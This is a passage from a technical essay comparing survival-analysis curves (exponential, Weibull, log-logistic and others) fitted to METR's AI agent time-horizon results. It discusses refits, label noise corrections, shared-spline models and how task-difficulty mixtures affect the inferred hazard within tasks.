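| 80% horizon | 77 min | 36 min | 36 min | 36 min |
| 90% horizon | 36 min | 10 min | 12 min | 14 min |
| 99% horizon | 3.5 min (h/69) | 12 s (h/1,160) | 27 s (h/520) | 78 s (h/185) |
| 99.9% horizon | 21 s | 0.3 s | 1.2 s | 14 s |
| Success on 8-hour tasks | 25% | 35% | 38% | 38% |
| Success on 30-hour tasks | 0.6% | 10% | 19% | 18% |
| Success on 40-hour tasks | 0.1% | 6% | 16% | 15% |
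| Success on 160-hour tasks | 1 in 10¹² | 0.2% | 6% | 5% |

Of the four curves, the exponential gives the highest success rates on short tasks and the lowest on long ones. Someone who picks it as a cautious assumption about month-long projects therefore also assumes that the agent is unusually reliable on three-minute tasks. The Weibull gives lower success rates than the log-logistic at both ends, but whether that makes it more cautious depends on the decision. Assuming a low success rate is cautious for a company deciding whether to trust an agent with its accounts. An evaluator deciding whether an agent could carry out a month-long cyberattack is cautious if it assumes a high one, so for that purpose the Weibull is less cautious than the log-logistic.

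Forcing the curves through a second point brings them much closer together on short tasks. The Weibull's 99% horizon is then a little under half of the log-logistic's, a modest gap considering how far 12 seconds is from 4 hours. Ord puts the Weibull's 99% horizon at one twentieth of the log-logistic's. With k at 0.6, a gap that wide would require β to be about 1.13, and the two curves would then differ by a factor of nearly two at the 80% horizon. A reliable measurement at 80% would therefore rule out much of that disagreement. Large differences can remain even so, because the log-normal passes through the same two points and has a 99% horizon more than six times the Weibull's.

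The gaps between the curves widen again at higher success rates. On short tasks, the chance of failure is roughly proportional to t for the exponential, t^β for the log-logistic and t^k for the Weibull, where t is task length. Reducing the failure rate from 1% to 0.1% therefore requires tasks about 10 times shorter on the exponential curve, 23 times shorter on the log-logistic and 46 times shorter on the Weibull.

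Matching the curves at a second point hardly reduces their disagreement on month-long tasks. At 160 hours, which is 40 times h and about a working month, the success rate is about 1 in 570 on the Weibull curve and about 1 in 16 on the log-logistic. That is a 35-fold difference between curves that agree to within a percentage point from 36 minutes to 4 hours. At 320 hours the difference is more than 500-fold. Doubling the length of a very long task multiplies log-logistic success by about 0.6, however long the task is. On the Weibull curve each doubling raises the success rate to the power 1.5, which lowers a 50% rate to about 35% but a 0.2% rate to about 0.01%. On the log-logistic curve, the 4-hour agent still has about a 1% chance of completing a task that takes a person a working year.

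METR's suite has far too few long tasks to show whether the Weibull or the log-logistic fits better. Its longest tasks take about 30 hours, where the success rate is 10% under the Weibull and 19% under the log-logistic. Telling those rates apart reliably would take more than a hundred different tasks of that length. Near the middle of the curves, the choice of formula may make little difference. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) analysed results on a set of mathematical programming problems with both an exponential in human time and METR's logistic curve. The two gave closely matching model rankings and horizons of the same order of magnitude.

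The task lengths that count as far from the middle increase as agents improve. For an agent with a 40-hour horizon, roughly that of the newest models, a working month is four times h, and the success rates are 6% on the exponential curve, 20% on the Weibull and 27% on the log-logistic. The disagreement about month-long work is much smaller than it was when horizons were 4 hours, and the large disagreement is now about tasks that take most of a year.

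### Families with more freedom

Statisticians who do not want to commit to one of these shapes often use the generalised gamma, which has three parameters, a scale s and two shapes a and c:

S(t) = Γ(a, (t/s)^c)/Γ(a).

Here Γ(a, x) is the integral of u^(a−1)e^(−u) from x to infinity, and Γ(a) is the same integral from zero. Setting a = 1 gives the Weibull, setting c = 1 as well gives the exponential, and the log-normal is the limit as a grows without bound. *How Uncertain is the Survival Extrapolation?* (Kearns, Stevens and colleagues, 2019), which compares seven curves that health economists commonly use, notes that the generalized gamma's hazard can also fall and then rise in a bathtub shape. Its horizons have no simple formula, so software finds them numerically.

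The extra parameter makes it possible to test the simpler curves against each other. *Collaborative Inference for Accelerated Failure Time Model Using Clinical Center‐Level Summary Statistics* describes such a test using q = 1/√a, which is 0 for the log-normal and 1 for the Weibull. The two points in the worked example are not enough for this test, because for any q between 0 and 1 a generalised gamma curve passes through both. Depending on q, the curve's success rate on month-long tasks can be anything from 0.2% to 5%. The log-logistic lies outside this family but within a larger one, the generalised F, which Kearns and colleagues dropped because their software could not always fit it.

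The Gompertz curve, familiar from studies of human mortality, has a hazard that grows or shrinks exponentially, λe^(θt). Its survival function is

S(t) = exp(−(λ/θ)(e^(θt) − 1)),

and its horizon at success rate p is (1/θ) × ln(1 + (θ/λ) ln(1/p)). With θ positive it describes ageing. With θ negative the hazard fades so quickly that, as Kearns and colleagues point out, survival never reaches zero. Passing through the 4-hour agent's two points requires a negative θ, and success then levels off at about 46%. The agent would complete almost half of the tasks that take a person a month, and also almost half of those that take a century. Nobody should believe this, but the two points themselves give no reason to reject it.

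In medicine a floor like this can make sense, since some patients are cured. *survextrap*, a statistical package for extrapolating survival, deliberately builds one in with S(t) = p + (1 − p)S₀(t), where p here is the share that never has the event and S₀ is an ordinary survival curve for everyone else. The same curve arises if every patient faces one hazard that fades to zero, and the data cannot separate the two explanations. For agents, a floor would mean that some tasks stay easy however long they are. That is plausible for repetitive work, but METR tries to keep such work out of its long tasks.

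### Ceilings

All the curves so far approach 100% success as tasks get shorter. Real agents may not. They may misread a trivial instruction, or meet a task whose scorer is broken, at a rate that has little to do with task length. A ceiling c represents this by multiplying the whole curve by a number below one. With the log-logistic, and keeping h as the 50% horizon, it gives

S(t) = c/(1 + (2c − 1)(t/h)^β), with horizons t = h × [(c/p − 1)/(2c − 1)]^(1/β).

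The second formula gives a positive horizon only when p is below c. If p equals c, the horizon is zero, and if p is above c, the quantity in brackets is negative and no horizon exists.

In its March 2026 note, METR tried a success-rate ceiling of 99.5%, loosely based on research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks between one time in 200 and one time in 100. This ceiling shortens the 4-hour agent's 99% horizon from 27 seconds to 12 when β is adjusted to about 0.74 to keep the 80% horizon at 36 minutes. Success on month-long tasks barely changes, from 6.3% to 6.1%. The agent no longer has a 99.9% horizon, which was 1.2 seconds, because it fails at least one task in 200 however short the tasks are.

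The ceiling also means that growth in the 50% horizon, h, no longer implies growth in the horizons at very high reliability. On an ordinary log-logistic curve with a fixed β, doubling h doubles every other horizon, including the 99.9% horizon. With a ceiling of 99.5%, there is no 99.9% horizon, however many times h doubles. Developers would have to raise the ceiling by removing whatever causes the failures on easy tasks, and METR's trend in h doesn't show how fast they are doing that.

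METR also tried a Cauchy curve, which has no ceiling but behaves almost as if it had one:

S(t) = 1/2 + (1/π) arctan(b ln(h/t)),

where b sets the steepness and the horizons are t = h × exp(−tan(π(p − 1/2))/b). Fitted through the same two points, it gives the 4-hour agent only about a 95% chance on a one-second task. Its 99% horizon exists mathematically but is far less than a trillionth of a second. At the other end it is more generous than the log-logistic, with 11% success on month-long tasks.

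Psychologists who measure perception met the same problem with people. A participant whose attention lapses can give a wrong answer even when the signal is obvious. *Psychophysical measurements in children* explains that with two options, a 5% lapse rate limits the top of the curve to 97.5%, because half of the guesses are right. *Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function* reports that lapses compress the curve vertically but leave its shape otherwise unchanged. An analyst who ignores them can still get both the midpoint and the slope badly wrong, because a curve that must reach 100% can fit errors on easy trials only by shifting or changing its slope. Researchers can estimate the lapse rate along with the rest of the curve, or include "catch trials" so easy that any error must be a lapse. METR's tasks of a few seconds could serve the same purpose for agents, though the suite has too few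 of them to distinguish a ceiling of 99.5% from one of 99.9%.

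## What happens when different curves are fitted to the same results

Several researchers, including some at METR, have refitted METR's first results with most of the curves described above. The refits give good reason to reject the exponential curve, but they don't show whether the Weibull or the log-logistic fits better. For the strongest AI models, other modelling decisions matter as much as the choice between those two.

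### The exponential against the Weibull

In 2025, Ord proposed a constant hazard based mostly on a visual comparison. For each of six agents, Ord laid an exponential curve over METR's chart of success rate against task length. The exponential curve matched some agents better than METR's log-logistic curve did and others worse, and Ord asked for a formal comparison.

An exponential curve puts the 80% horizon at 0.32 of the 50% horizon. As part of his case for the exponential, Ord compared this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time. Its 80% horizon was 15 minutes and its 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which he considered within the noise. Noise could reasonably explain one model's ratio, but METR's paper reported 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, or ratios of 0.17 to 0.25. If noise were the only cause, some models should have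 had ratios above 0.32. In the Weibull's horizon formula, the reported ratios give k between 0.63 and 0.82. The evidence against the exponential is somewhat weaker than these ratios suggest, because they come from log-logistic fits that a mistake in METR's code, described below, had made too flat.

The human results were a clearer exception to a constant hazard. People succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of 12-hour tasks. With a half-life of 1.5 hours, a 12-hour task is eight half-lives long, so a constant hazard would give a success rate of 0.4%. Ord's essay gives 6.25%, apparently from halving the success rate each time the task length doubles, so the mismatch is much larger than Ord stated. It may not reflect how any one person works, though, because METR's human chart pools people of different ability and, as Ord pointed out, a mixture of exponential curves falls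 more slowly than a single one.

The exponential has fitted well on other tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* sorted 50 problems into six bins by human time and fitted an exponential to each model's success rates by bin. Across 22 model configurations, the median R², the share of the variation between bins that the curve accounts for, was 0.92. It was 0.994 for GPT-5.4 but only 0.47 for GPT-5.1. This is a weak test because each fit used at most six points. The paper also dropped any bin in which a model solved nothing, which removes evidence about the long-task tail. It notes that a Project Euler problem usually requires finding one mathematical reduction, with little left to do afterwards, so the exponential can fit well even on tasks that mostly lack the chain of steps used to justify it.

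In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted a Weibull and a log-logistic curve to each model's results in METR's data, as Ord and Zhao both recount. Hamilton found that the Weibull shape parameter, k, was below 1 for every model. It was between about 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, and about 0.37 for humans. The human value fits the chart that had troubled Ord, since a Weibull curve with k at 0.37 and a 1.5-hour median gives 22% success on 12-hour tasks.

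Hamilton compared the Weibull and log-logistic curves using the Bayesian information criterion, which favours curves that make the observed results more likely and penalises each parameter. Both curves have two parameters, so the penalties are equal and the criterion favours the curve with the higher likelihood. The Weibull scored better for seven language models and the log-logistic for another seven. A joint analysis of all the models slightly favoured the log-logistic.

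These results persuaded Ord in February to give up the assumption of a constant hazard, because the Weibull shape parameter k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would have proved little, since the exponential is a special case of the Weibull and a Weibull can therefore always fit at least as well. The low values of k are good evidence about the shape of the success curve, but Zhao shows that these fits cannot determine whether an agent's risk of failure falls as it works through a task.

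Ord also said that k clustered around 0.6 and changed little as models improved. If k stays the same, the 99% horizon doubles whenever the 50% horizon does. Claude Opus 4.5 should have been an exception, because it had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, which is what a lower, more human-like k would produce. But its fitted k was similar to that of other agents. Ord found this puzzling and suggested that the data on any individual model might be too noisy.

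Uncertainty in k also makes the 99% horizon very uncertain. That horizon is 1/1,160 of the 50% horizon if k is 0.6 and about 1/110 if k is 0.9. Hamilton's range of k for leading models lies between those two values, so even if the Weibull is the right curve, an estimate of the 99% horizon could be wrong by a factor of ten.

### Why separately fitted curves differ so much at 99%

Ord reports a 20-fold gap between the Weibull and log-logistic horizons at 99% success, but Hamilton writes that the Weibull horizon is 10 times shorter at 99.9%, and then that it is 100 times shorter, also at 99.9%. One of Hamilton's two success levels must be a mistake, and the 10-fold figure probably belongs to 99%. With k at 0.6, a log-logistic curve that produces Ord's 20-fold gap at 99% produces a gap of about 120-fold at 99.9%, close to Hamilton's larger figure.

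In the previous section's worked example, the two curves shared an 80% horizon, so the gap between them at 99% was only a little over twofold. Hamilton fitted each curve separately, so their 80% horizons could differ, and Ord's figure implies that they did, by a factor of nearly two. Hamilton described the two curves as basically equal between 20% and 80% success, but a twofold difference looks small on a chart that spans a hundredfold range.

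Most of the twentyfold gap at 99% comes from the fitted slopes. On a logarithmic scale, the log-logistic's 99% horizon is 3.3 times as far from the 50% horizon as its 80% horizon is, so a 1.94-fold difference at 80% grows to 1.94 to the power 3.3, or about ninefold, at 99%. The remaining factor of 2.2 is the difference the two formulas would show at 99% even if they agreed at 80%.

Ord's figure also implies an unusually steep log-logistic slope. With β at 1.13, the 50% horizon is 3.4 times the 80% horizon, compared with four to six times in METR's 2025 paper. METR's later fits for Claude Opus 4.6, discussed next, imply that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a third to a half as long as the log-logistic's. Ord was right that the 99% horizon is very uncertain, but one twentieth should not be used as a general conversion factor between the curves.

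### METR's refits

Alexander Barry's March 2026 note for METR on modelling assumptions gives the fullest comparison of curves. It followed the discovery of a mistake in METR's code, which was supposed to maximise the likelihood but also subtracted a penalty proportional to β². This practice, known as regularisation, keeps estimates from becoming extreme when data are scarce, but here it pulled every slope toward zero and made every success curve too flat.

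The penalty flattened the fitted curves, and its effect on the 50% horizon depended on how strong the model was. A strong model passes most of the suite, so a flatter curve that still accounts for those passes has to cross 50% at a longer task length. For a weak model, the crossing moves toward shorter tasks. When METR removed the penalty on 3 March, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less. The 80% horizons had generally been too low for all models under the penalty.

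Barry then looked at how failures on easy tasks affect the fit. The log-logistic curve predicts almost certain success on tasks far shorter than the horizon, but real agents occasionally fail them. A failure lowers the log-likelihood by 0.7 if the curve gives a 50% chance of success, and by 6.9 if it gives a 99.9% chance. A few failures on easy tasks can therefore outweigh many ordinary results and flatten the whole fitted curve.

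Barry changed every result for Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes to a pass. An agent with that record would be strictly better than the real one, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to just over 2 hours. Under the log-logistic formula, these changes lower predicted success on a task that takes a person a working month (167 hours) from about 17% to about 6%. The agent's results on long tasks are the same in both cases. The prediction changes because the fit uses failures on tasks of a few minutes to estimate success on tasks of a few weeks.

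Barry tried eleven alternatives to the standard fit. One kept the log-logistic curve but gave all models the same slope. Four others were the Weibull curve, the Cauchy curve, the log-logistic with a 99.5% ceiling, and a version of that ceiling model that treats repeated runs of a task as related. Two more minimised the squared error of the predictions instead of maximising the likelihood, which makes surprising failures less influential. The last four, discussed below, assume no formula for the curve.

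For Opus 4.6, the reasonable alternatives differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. Most gave a lower 50% horizon than METR's standard fit, by up to 35%, and many gave a higher 80% horizon, by up to 100%. These changes are substantial but generally stay within METR's very wide confidence interval for this model. Estimates for other models changed less. Barry focused on Opus 4.6 because it was the strongest model measured at the time, so its curve depended most on assumptions about tasks longer than any in the suite.

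### Which curve predicts best

A more flexible curve can fit existing data more closely but predict new data worse, so Barry tested the fits on tasks left out of the fitting. For each model, the test removes one family of related tasks, fits the curve to the rest, and scores its predictions for the missing family, repeating this for every family. If the test left out single tasks instead, a curve could predict a task well because it had been fitted to a near copy.

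The log-logistic with one slope shared by all models had the lowest error on both measures. The Weibull, most of the other log-logistic versions and one of the formula-free methods came next, with about equal errors. METR's standard curve is also log-logistic, so this result is little evidence about the merits of different survival distributions. It does suggest that the slopes METR estimates for individual models are mostly noise.

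That has an odd consequence for what a time horizon measures. If β is fixed, the likelihood is highest when

Σ w(S − p(t)) = 0,

where the sum runs over the tasks, w is a task's weight, S is the model's actual success rate on it and p(t) is the success rate that the curve predicts. In other words, the predicted number of passes must equal the actual number, after weighting. Which tasks the model passed has no effect on h. Two agents with the same weighted total get the same horizon, even if one passed only short tasks and the other passed a strange mixture.

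*How to game the METR plot* fixed β at 0.7, used only each model's overall accuracy and the lengths of the tasks, and recovered the same exponential trend in horizons. It suggested that horizons might therefore add little to plain accuracy. That is fair for ranking models, but forecasters want a figure in hours, and the human times are needed to convert accuracy into hours.

If all models share a slope, the 80% horizon adds no information to the 50% horizon, because it is always the 50% horizon divided by a constant (about 5.2 in Barry's fit). Two models with the same 50% horizon must then be equally reliable at every task length, which is a strong assumption about agents that developers train in different ways. The shared slope's success on held-out tasks shows that METR has too little data to measure differences in slope well, but such differences may still exist.

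### Fits without a formula

Barry uses four methods that let the data determine the curve's shape instead of choosing a formula. The simplest averages the success rate over all tasks within a factor of two of a given length. LOESS, a standard smoothing method, fits a separate line around each point and gives nearby tasks more weight. The other two methods force the curve to fall as tasks get longer. A monotone spline joins smooth pieces into one curve, and isotonic regression finds the best-fitting decreasing sequence of success rates.

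These methods estimate the 50% horizon from tasks of about that length, whereas fitting a two-parameter curve also uses results from much shorter and longer tasks. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* used local regression to estimate the success rate at each task length and kept every length at which 50% was still plausible. The upward trend across models was similar to METR's, but the resulting intervals were generally wider, so some of the precision of METR's intervals comes from the assumed formula.

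Local methods also reveal where a formula fits the results poorly. According to the same post, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours and on none lasting two to four hours. METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes, even though the model passed more than half of the one-to-two-hour tasks. Only six tasks lasted two to four hours, and most were cybersecurity contests. A smooth curve cannot match such a sudden drop, and probably should not, because another six tasks might not have produced one.

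In METR's January note on the limitations of time horizons, Thomas Kwa recommended a monotone spline to anyone with a large enough benchmark who wants horizons at success rates above 50%. Kwa gave several reasons why METR (2026) had not used one. The 80% horizon began as an afterthought, a simple curve is easier to understand, and reproducing the analysis already takes about 300,000 logistic fits. The most important is that METR has too few tasks to estimate more than a couple of extra parameters. In Barry's test, separate splines for each model did not beat the shared-slope curve.

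Formula-free methods such as LOESS cannot estimate success beyond the range of the data, such as on a 200-hour task when the longest task in the suite takes 30 hours. They are useful for checking the middle of the curve, but not for forecasting the long-task tail.

### Noise in the human times

All these fits treat each task's human time as exact. Barry estimated the error by comparing people who had completed the same task, and found that about 80% of individual times fall within a factor of three of the task's true length. Averaging several people's times reduces the error. For tasks without usable measurements, METR relies on estimates, and about 80% of those fall within a factor of four, so a task estimated at 30 hours could easily take 8 hours or 120.

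Task-length labels that are too high do not cancel out those that are too low. The longest labels are disproportionately likely to be too high, since overestimation is partly why they are the longest. A strong agent that passes such a task gets credit for a longer task than it completed, which raises its 50% horizon. Labels that are too low make some failures look like failures on short tasks, which lowers the 80% horizon.

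As a first check, Barry capped every task-length label at 8 hours. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10 to 15%. Some horizons stayed above 8 hours, so long tasks with badly overestimated lengths are not the only reason for the high figures.

The second check used SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". The noise in the data can't be removed, so Barry added more by applying random errors of various sizes to the human times. He created 200 altered datasets for each size and refitted the curve to each dataset. More noise generally gave longer 50% horizons. Barry then extended that relationship backwards to estimate the horizon with no noise.

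For Opus 4.6, correcting for noisy labels lowers the 50% horizon of the standard log-logistic fit by 36% and raises its 80% horizon by 9%. For models before Opus 4.5, noise had little effect on the 50% horizon. The correction would therefore lower the end of METR's trend line more than the rest, and noisy labels may explain some of the recent acceleration.

The table gives the horizons for Opus 4.6 from Barry's fits, before and after the correction. METR reports the corrected figures and the percentage changes, which together give the uncorrected Weibull and shared-slope figures. The last two columns are rougher than the first two because they come from extending each fitted curve into its tails with the formulas from the previous section.

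| Fit to Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Implied 99% horizon | Implied success on 167-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic | 12.0 h | 1 h 10 min | 19 s | 17% |
| Log-logistic, shared slope | 8.4 h | 1 h 36 min | 2 min | 8% |
| Weibull | 11.2 h | 1 h 8 min | 8 s | 7% |
| Log-logistic, corrected for noise | 7.6 h | 1 h 16 min | 71 s | 8% |
| Log-logistic, shared slope, corrected | 7.9 h | 1 h 30 min | 2 min | 7% |
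| Weibull, corrected for noise | 6.8 h | 1 h 14 min | 41 s | 0.3% |

The six fits differ by less than a factor of two at the 50% horizon, by a factor of 1.4 at the 80% horizon, and by a factor of about 16 at the 99% horizon. Their predicted success rates on month-long tasks differ by a factor of more than 50. The choice of distribution is only partly responsible for these differences. Before the correction, switching from the log-logistic to the Weibull lowers predicted success on month-long tasks from 17% to 7%, and keeping the log-logistic but sharing its slope lowers it to 8%. After the correction, the two log-logistic versions almost agree, and the Weibull predicts a much lower success rate.

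Errors in the human task times flatten any success curve, which lowers the fitted Weibull k and overstates the evidence against the exponential (k = 1). For Opus 4.6, the uncorrected Weibull horizons imply a k of about 0.50, and the horizons corrected for these errors imply about 0.66. On these figures, the errors explain some of the evidence for k below 1, but not all of it.

The direction of the bias seems well founded, but its estimated size does not. SIMEX extrapolates beyond any data, and Barry warned against relying on its exact results. Doubling the noise raised the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by between zero and 150%, and Barry could not rule out any true correction between zero and 60%. The added noise sometimes produced LOESS curves that never fell to 50%, so that method gave no corrected figure.

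### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian found a misfit that all the two-parameter curves share. Each of those curves falls steadily as the logarithm of task length rises. Nguyen and Fithian let the data decide how quickly difficulty increases at each length, but required the pattern to be the same for all 26 AI models. Their first model is

log-odds of success = α − β f(log t),

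where α is the ability of the AI model, β is a slope that all the models share, and f is a monotone spline. If f is a straight line, this is the shared-slope log-logistic. Pooling the models gives the spline much more data than Barry's separate splines had, which probably explains why it did better.

The fitted f is close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means that a typical 30-minute task in the suite is hardly more difficult for an AI model than a typical 2-minute one. Raising a 50% horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

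In a survival curve, this flat stretch means that the hazard drops almost to zero at 2 minutes and rises again at around 30. Exponential, Weibull, log-logistic and log-normal curves cannot produce that pattern. It may be due to METR's tasks as much as to AI. Barry noted that the kinds of task common at a given length strongly influence the results. A group of unusually hard 2-minute tasks or easy 30-minute tasks would produce the same flat stretch.

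Their second model, which comes from item response theory, gives each task its own difficulty. The spline gives the average difficulty at each task length, and a task can be harder or easier than that average, partly because of its family. The model also allows for similar results across repeated runs. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the runs either all passed or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent and succeeded at the rates the shared-slope curve predicts.

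If tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, an 80% horizon can mean either the length at which an agent has an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty or the length at which it passes 80% of randomly chosen tasks. The second is shorter, because the hard tasks lower the average success rate by more than the easy ones raise it. In an item-response analysis by Jonas Moss, which Zhao summarises, the two 80% horizons differed by about a factor of ten. Nguyen and Fithian use the second meaning, which is the relevant one for someone about to give an agent a new task.

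The models were tested by splitting the 79 task families into five groups and predicting each group from the other four. Predictions were graded with four scores, each with three ways of weighting the tasks, for 12 measures in total. Some scores grade the whole success curve, and others grade a particular horizon. For the 80% horizon, the penalty is 0.8 points for a failure on a task shorter than the claimed horizon and 0.2 for a success on a longer one, which discourages claiming a horizon that is too long or too short. Both of the paper's models beat the shared-slope log-logistic on all 12 measures, and the shared-slope log-logistic beat METR's original method on 11 of them.

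This is the best evidence so far that one success curve predicts METR's results better than another. The improvement comes mainly from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, whose curves pass through the flat stretch. For most individual models, the uncertainty is too large to show any difference. For the strongest models, the new curves nearly coincide with the log-logistic, so using them makes little difference to current forecasts.

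The shared spline also casts doubt on what METR's chart measures. Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores α, once rescaled to match METR's horizons, agreed with them almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). Their own time-horizon estimates agreed less well with METR's. By assuming a straight line, METR may therefore have measured general ability well but converted it to hours slightly inaccurately.

### What fit statistics can decide

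Fit statistics can rule out a curve that is wrong in the middle. The exponential is the clearest case, because fixing its 50% horizon also fixes its 80% horizon, and METR has many tasks in that range. The flat stretch is another case, because there are many tasks there and 26 AI models have attempted them.

The Weibull and the log-logistic are much harder to tell apart, because they differ noticeably only on the longest tasks in the suite. For the 4-hour agent in the previous section, a single 30-hour task gives more evidence about which is right than 150 tasks between 36 minutes and 4 hours. METR has few such long tasks, and their human times are the least reliable.

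Testing on held-out tasks doesn't show which curve is right for longer tasks, because the held-out families come from the same suite, whose tasks take up to 30 hours. Two curves can tie on every score and still differ more than twentyfold on month-long tasks, as the corrected fits for Opus 4.6 do. Nguyen and Fithian used 12 measures, which include the 50% and 80% horizons but none near 99%.

An extreme example shows what happens when a measure depends on the tails. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post, defines a model's horizon as the task length at which its log-logistic curve crosses the human one. Setting the two curves equal gives

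log t = (β₁ log h₁ − β₂ log h₂)/(β₁ − β₂),

where the subscripts stand for the model and the humans. If the slopes are nearly equal, the denominator is close to zero and a tiny change in either slope moves the crossing enormously. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* reports a crossing at about 840,000 years. Its author warned readers not to over-interpret the figure and called for better human baselines. Both curves may fit the available tasks perfectly well.

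Adding long tasks would help more than fitting more elaborate curves. In the release note for its current suite, METR (2026) reported that the number of tasks of 8 hours or more had risen from 14 to 31. With the new suite, the upper confidence limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. The choice of tasks also matters at least as much as the choice of curve. When Barry left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of this drop came from removing the five RE-Bench tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor.

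Even a perfect fit up to 30 hours would not show how success rates fall on longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the roughly straight relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time should continue for those tasks, and they describe a scenario where the curve bends again after one day. A second flat stretch there would let horizons grow from days to weeks with little improvement in ability, while a steep stretch would slow that growth. METR's *Notes* page, which listed its informal research updates up to mid-November 2026, includes no study of curve fitting after Barry's.

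## Whether the way agents fail shows which curve is right

When two curves fit the test results equally well, knowing how agents fail might still favour one of them. Ord made this kind of argument in February 2026, when he slightly preferred the Weibull curve to the log-logistic because it seemed more plausible to him before considering the data. Such an argument requires knowing whether an agent's risk of failure rises or falls as the agent gets further into a task. People have drawn opposite conclusions about this from METR's results, and the success curve alone is compatible with both.

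### Compounding errors or early failures

On one account, errors compound. An agent building a program makes a poor design choice in the first hour, then keeps adding code that depends on it, so more and more can break. Its hazard rises as it works, which means a Weibull shape k above 1. An agent with a 4-hour horizon and k = 2 would be very reliable on short tasks, with a 99% horizon of 29 minutes, but would complete only 6% of 8-hour tasks.

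On the other account, most failures happen early, when the agent misreads the instructions or lacks a skill the task needs. If it gets past that point, it usually finishes, partly because it notices and fixes its own mistakes. The hazard therefore falls as the task goes on, and k is below 1. With k at 0.6, the same two figures are 12 seconds and 35%.

The exponential curve lies between these two, with the same risk in every hour. In 2025 Ord took its good fit as indirect evidence that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. After the Weibull fits, Ord concluded instead that hazards "systematically decline as the task goes on". That would favour the account in which agents fail early or recover. But the fits compare different tasks of different lengths, and differences between the tasks can produce the same pattern.

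### A mixture of tasks looks like recovery

Suppose that half of the tasks at every length are routine and half are fiddly. The agent has a 10% chance of failing in each hour of human work on routine tasks, and a 50% chance on fiddly ones. Both risks stay constant, and the agent never recovers from a mistake.

| Task length | Success on routine tasks | Success on fiddly tasks | Success on all tasks | Apparent hazard in the last hour |
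|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 25% | 53% | 24% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 13% | 43% | 19% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 6% | 36% | 16% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 0.4% | 22% | 11% |

An analyst who sees only the overall success rates would find that the hazard falls from 30% to 11%. It falls because routine tasks make up a growing share of the agent's successes as tasks get longer. At 4 hours they make up 91%, so going from 4 hours to 5 adds little more than the 10% risk of routine tasks.

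This effect is well known in demography, and Zhao traces it to a 1979 paper on human mortality by James Vaupel, Kenneth Manton and Eric Stallard. They used "frailty" to mean an unobserved factor that makes one person more likely to die than another of the same age. The frailest people tend to die first, so the survivors are increasingly robust, and the group's death rate rises more slowly than any member's risk. For agents, frailty is a property of the task that makes one two-hour task harder than another.

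Ord had already noted in a footnote to his 2025 essay that some tasks may be easier than others per unit of time, so every task could have a constant hazard without this being visible in the aggregate. Such differences can have a large effect. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards but different difficulties, a Weibull curve fitted to the results had a k of 0.53, lower than the 0.6 to 0.9 reported for leading models.

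In November 2026 Zhao worked out exactly how much the success curve leaves open. In this model, the chance of success on a task of length t is

p = exp(−Z (t/s)^k),

where s sets the time scale, k is the shape of the hazard within a task, and Z is the task's frailty, which varies from task to task but has the same distribution at every length. The success curve is the average of p over all values of Z. Zhao proved that this average can be a log-logistic curve with slope β whenever k is at least β, and never when k is smaller.

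When k = β, the derivation is the same as for the earlier mixture of exponentially distributed constant hazards, which gave 1/(1 + t/h). Replacing t/h with (t/s)^β gives the log-logistic curve. A larger k needs a wider spread of frailty, with a few tasks so hard that the average of Z is infinite. A smaller k cannot produce the curve. For very short tasks, the log-logistic failure rate shrinks in proportion to t^β, but with a smaller k each task's own failure rate shrinks more slowly, and so does their average.

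Averaging over tasks can therefore flatten a curve but not steepen it, so the fitted slope gives only a lower limit on k. The 4-hour agent in the earlier examples had a β of about 0.73. The same success curve could come from tasks with falling hazards (k = 0.8), constant hazards (k = 1) or steeply rising hazards (k = 5). Likewise, a Weibull fit with k = 0.6 shows only that k within tasks is at least 0.6.

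More tasks or more precise human times would not resolve the ambiguity, because it would remain even if we knew the success curve perfectly. The mechanistic argument for preferring a Weibull curve is also much weaker, because both curves are compatible with compounding errors and with early failure.

### What repeated runs add

METR runs each agent several times on the same task, and the agreement between those runs provides information that the success curve does not. If an agent had a 50% chance of success on each attempt at every task near its horizon, six runs would all give the same result on only 3% of those tasks. METR reports that GPT-5's runs all agreed on about two thirds of them. In Nguyen and Fithian's analysis, the runs agreed in 83% of all sets, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent.

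Nguyen and Fithian mainly treat this agreement as a sign of redundant data, and their model gives less weight to agents and tasks with many runs. Zhao uses it to estimate k. Suppose an agent attempts the same task twice. If the runs are independent given the task, the chance that both succeed is

p² = exp(−2Z (t/s)^k).

Requiring a second run to succeed as well doubles the exponent. Making the task 2^(1/k) times as long also doubles it, because 2^(1/k) raised to the power k is 2. So the chance that two runs both succeed at length t equals the chance that one run succeeds at length 2^(1/k) × t. This remains true after averaging over tasks, whatever the distribution of frailty.

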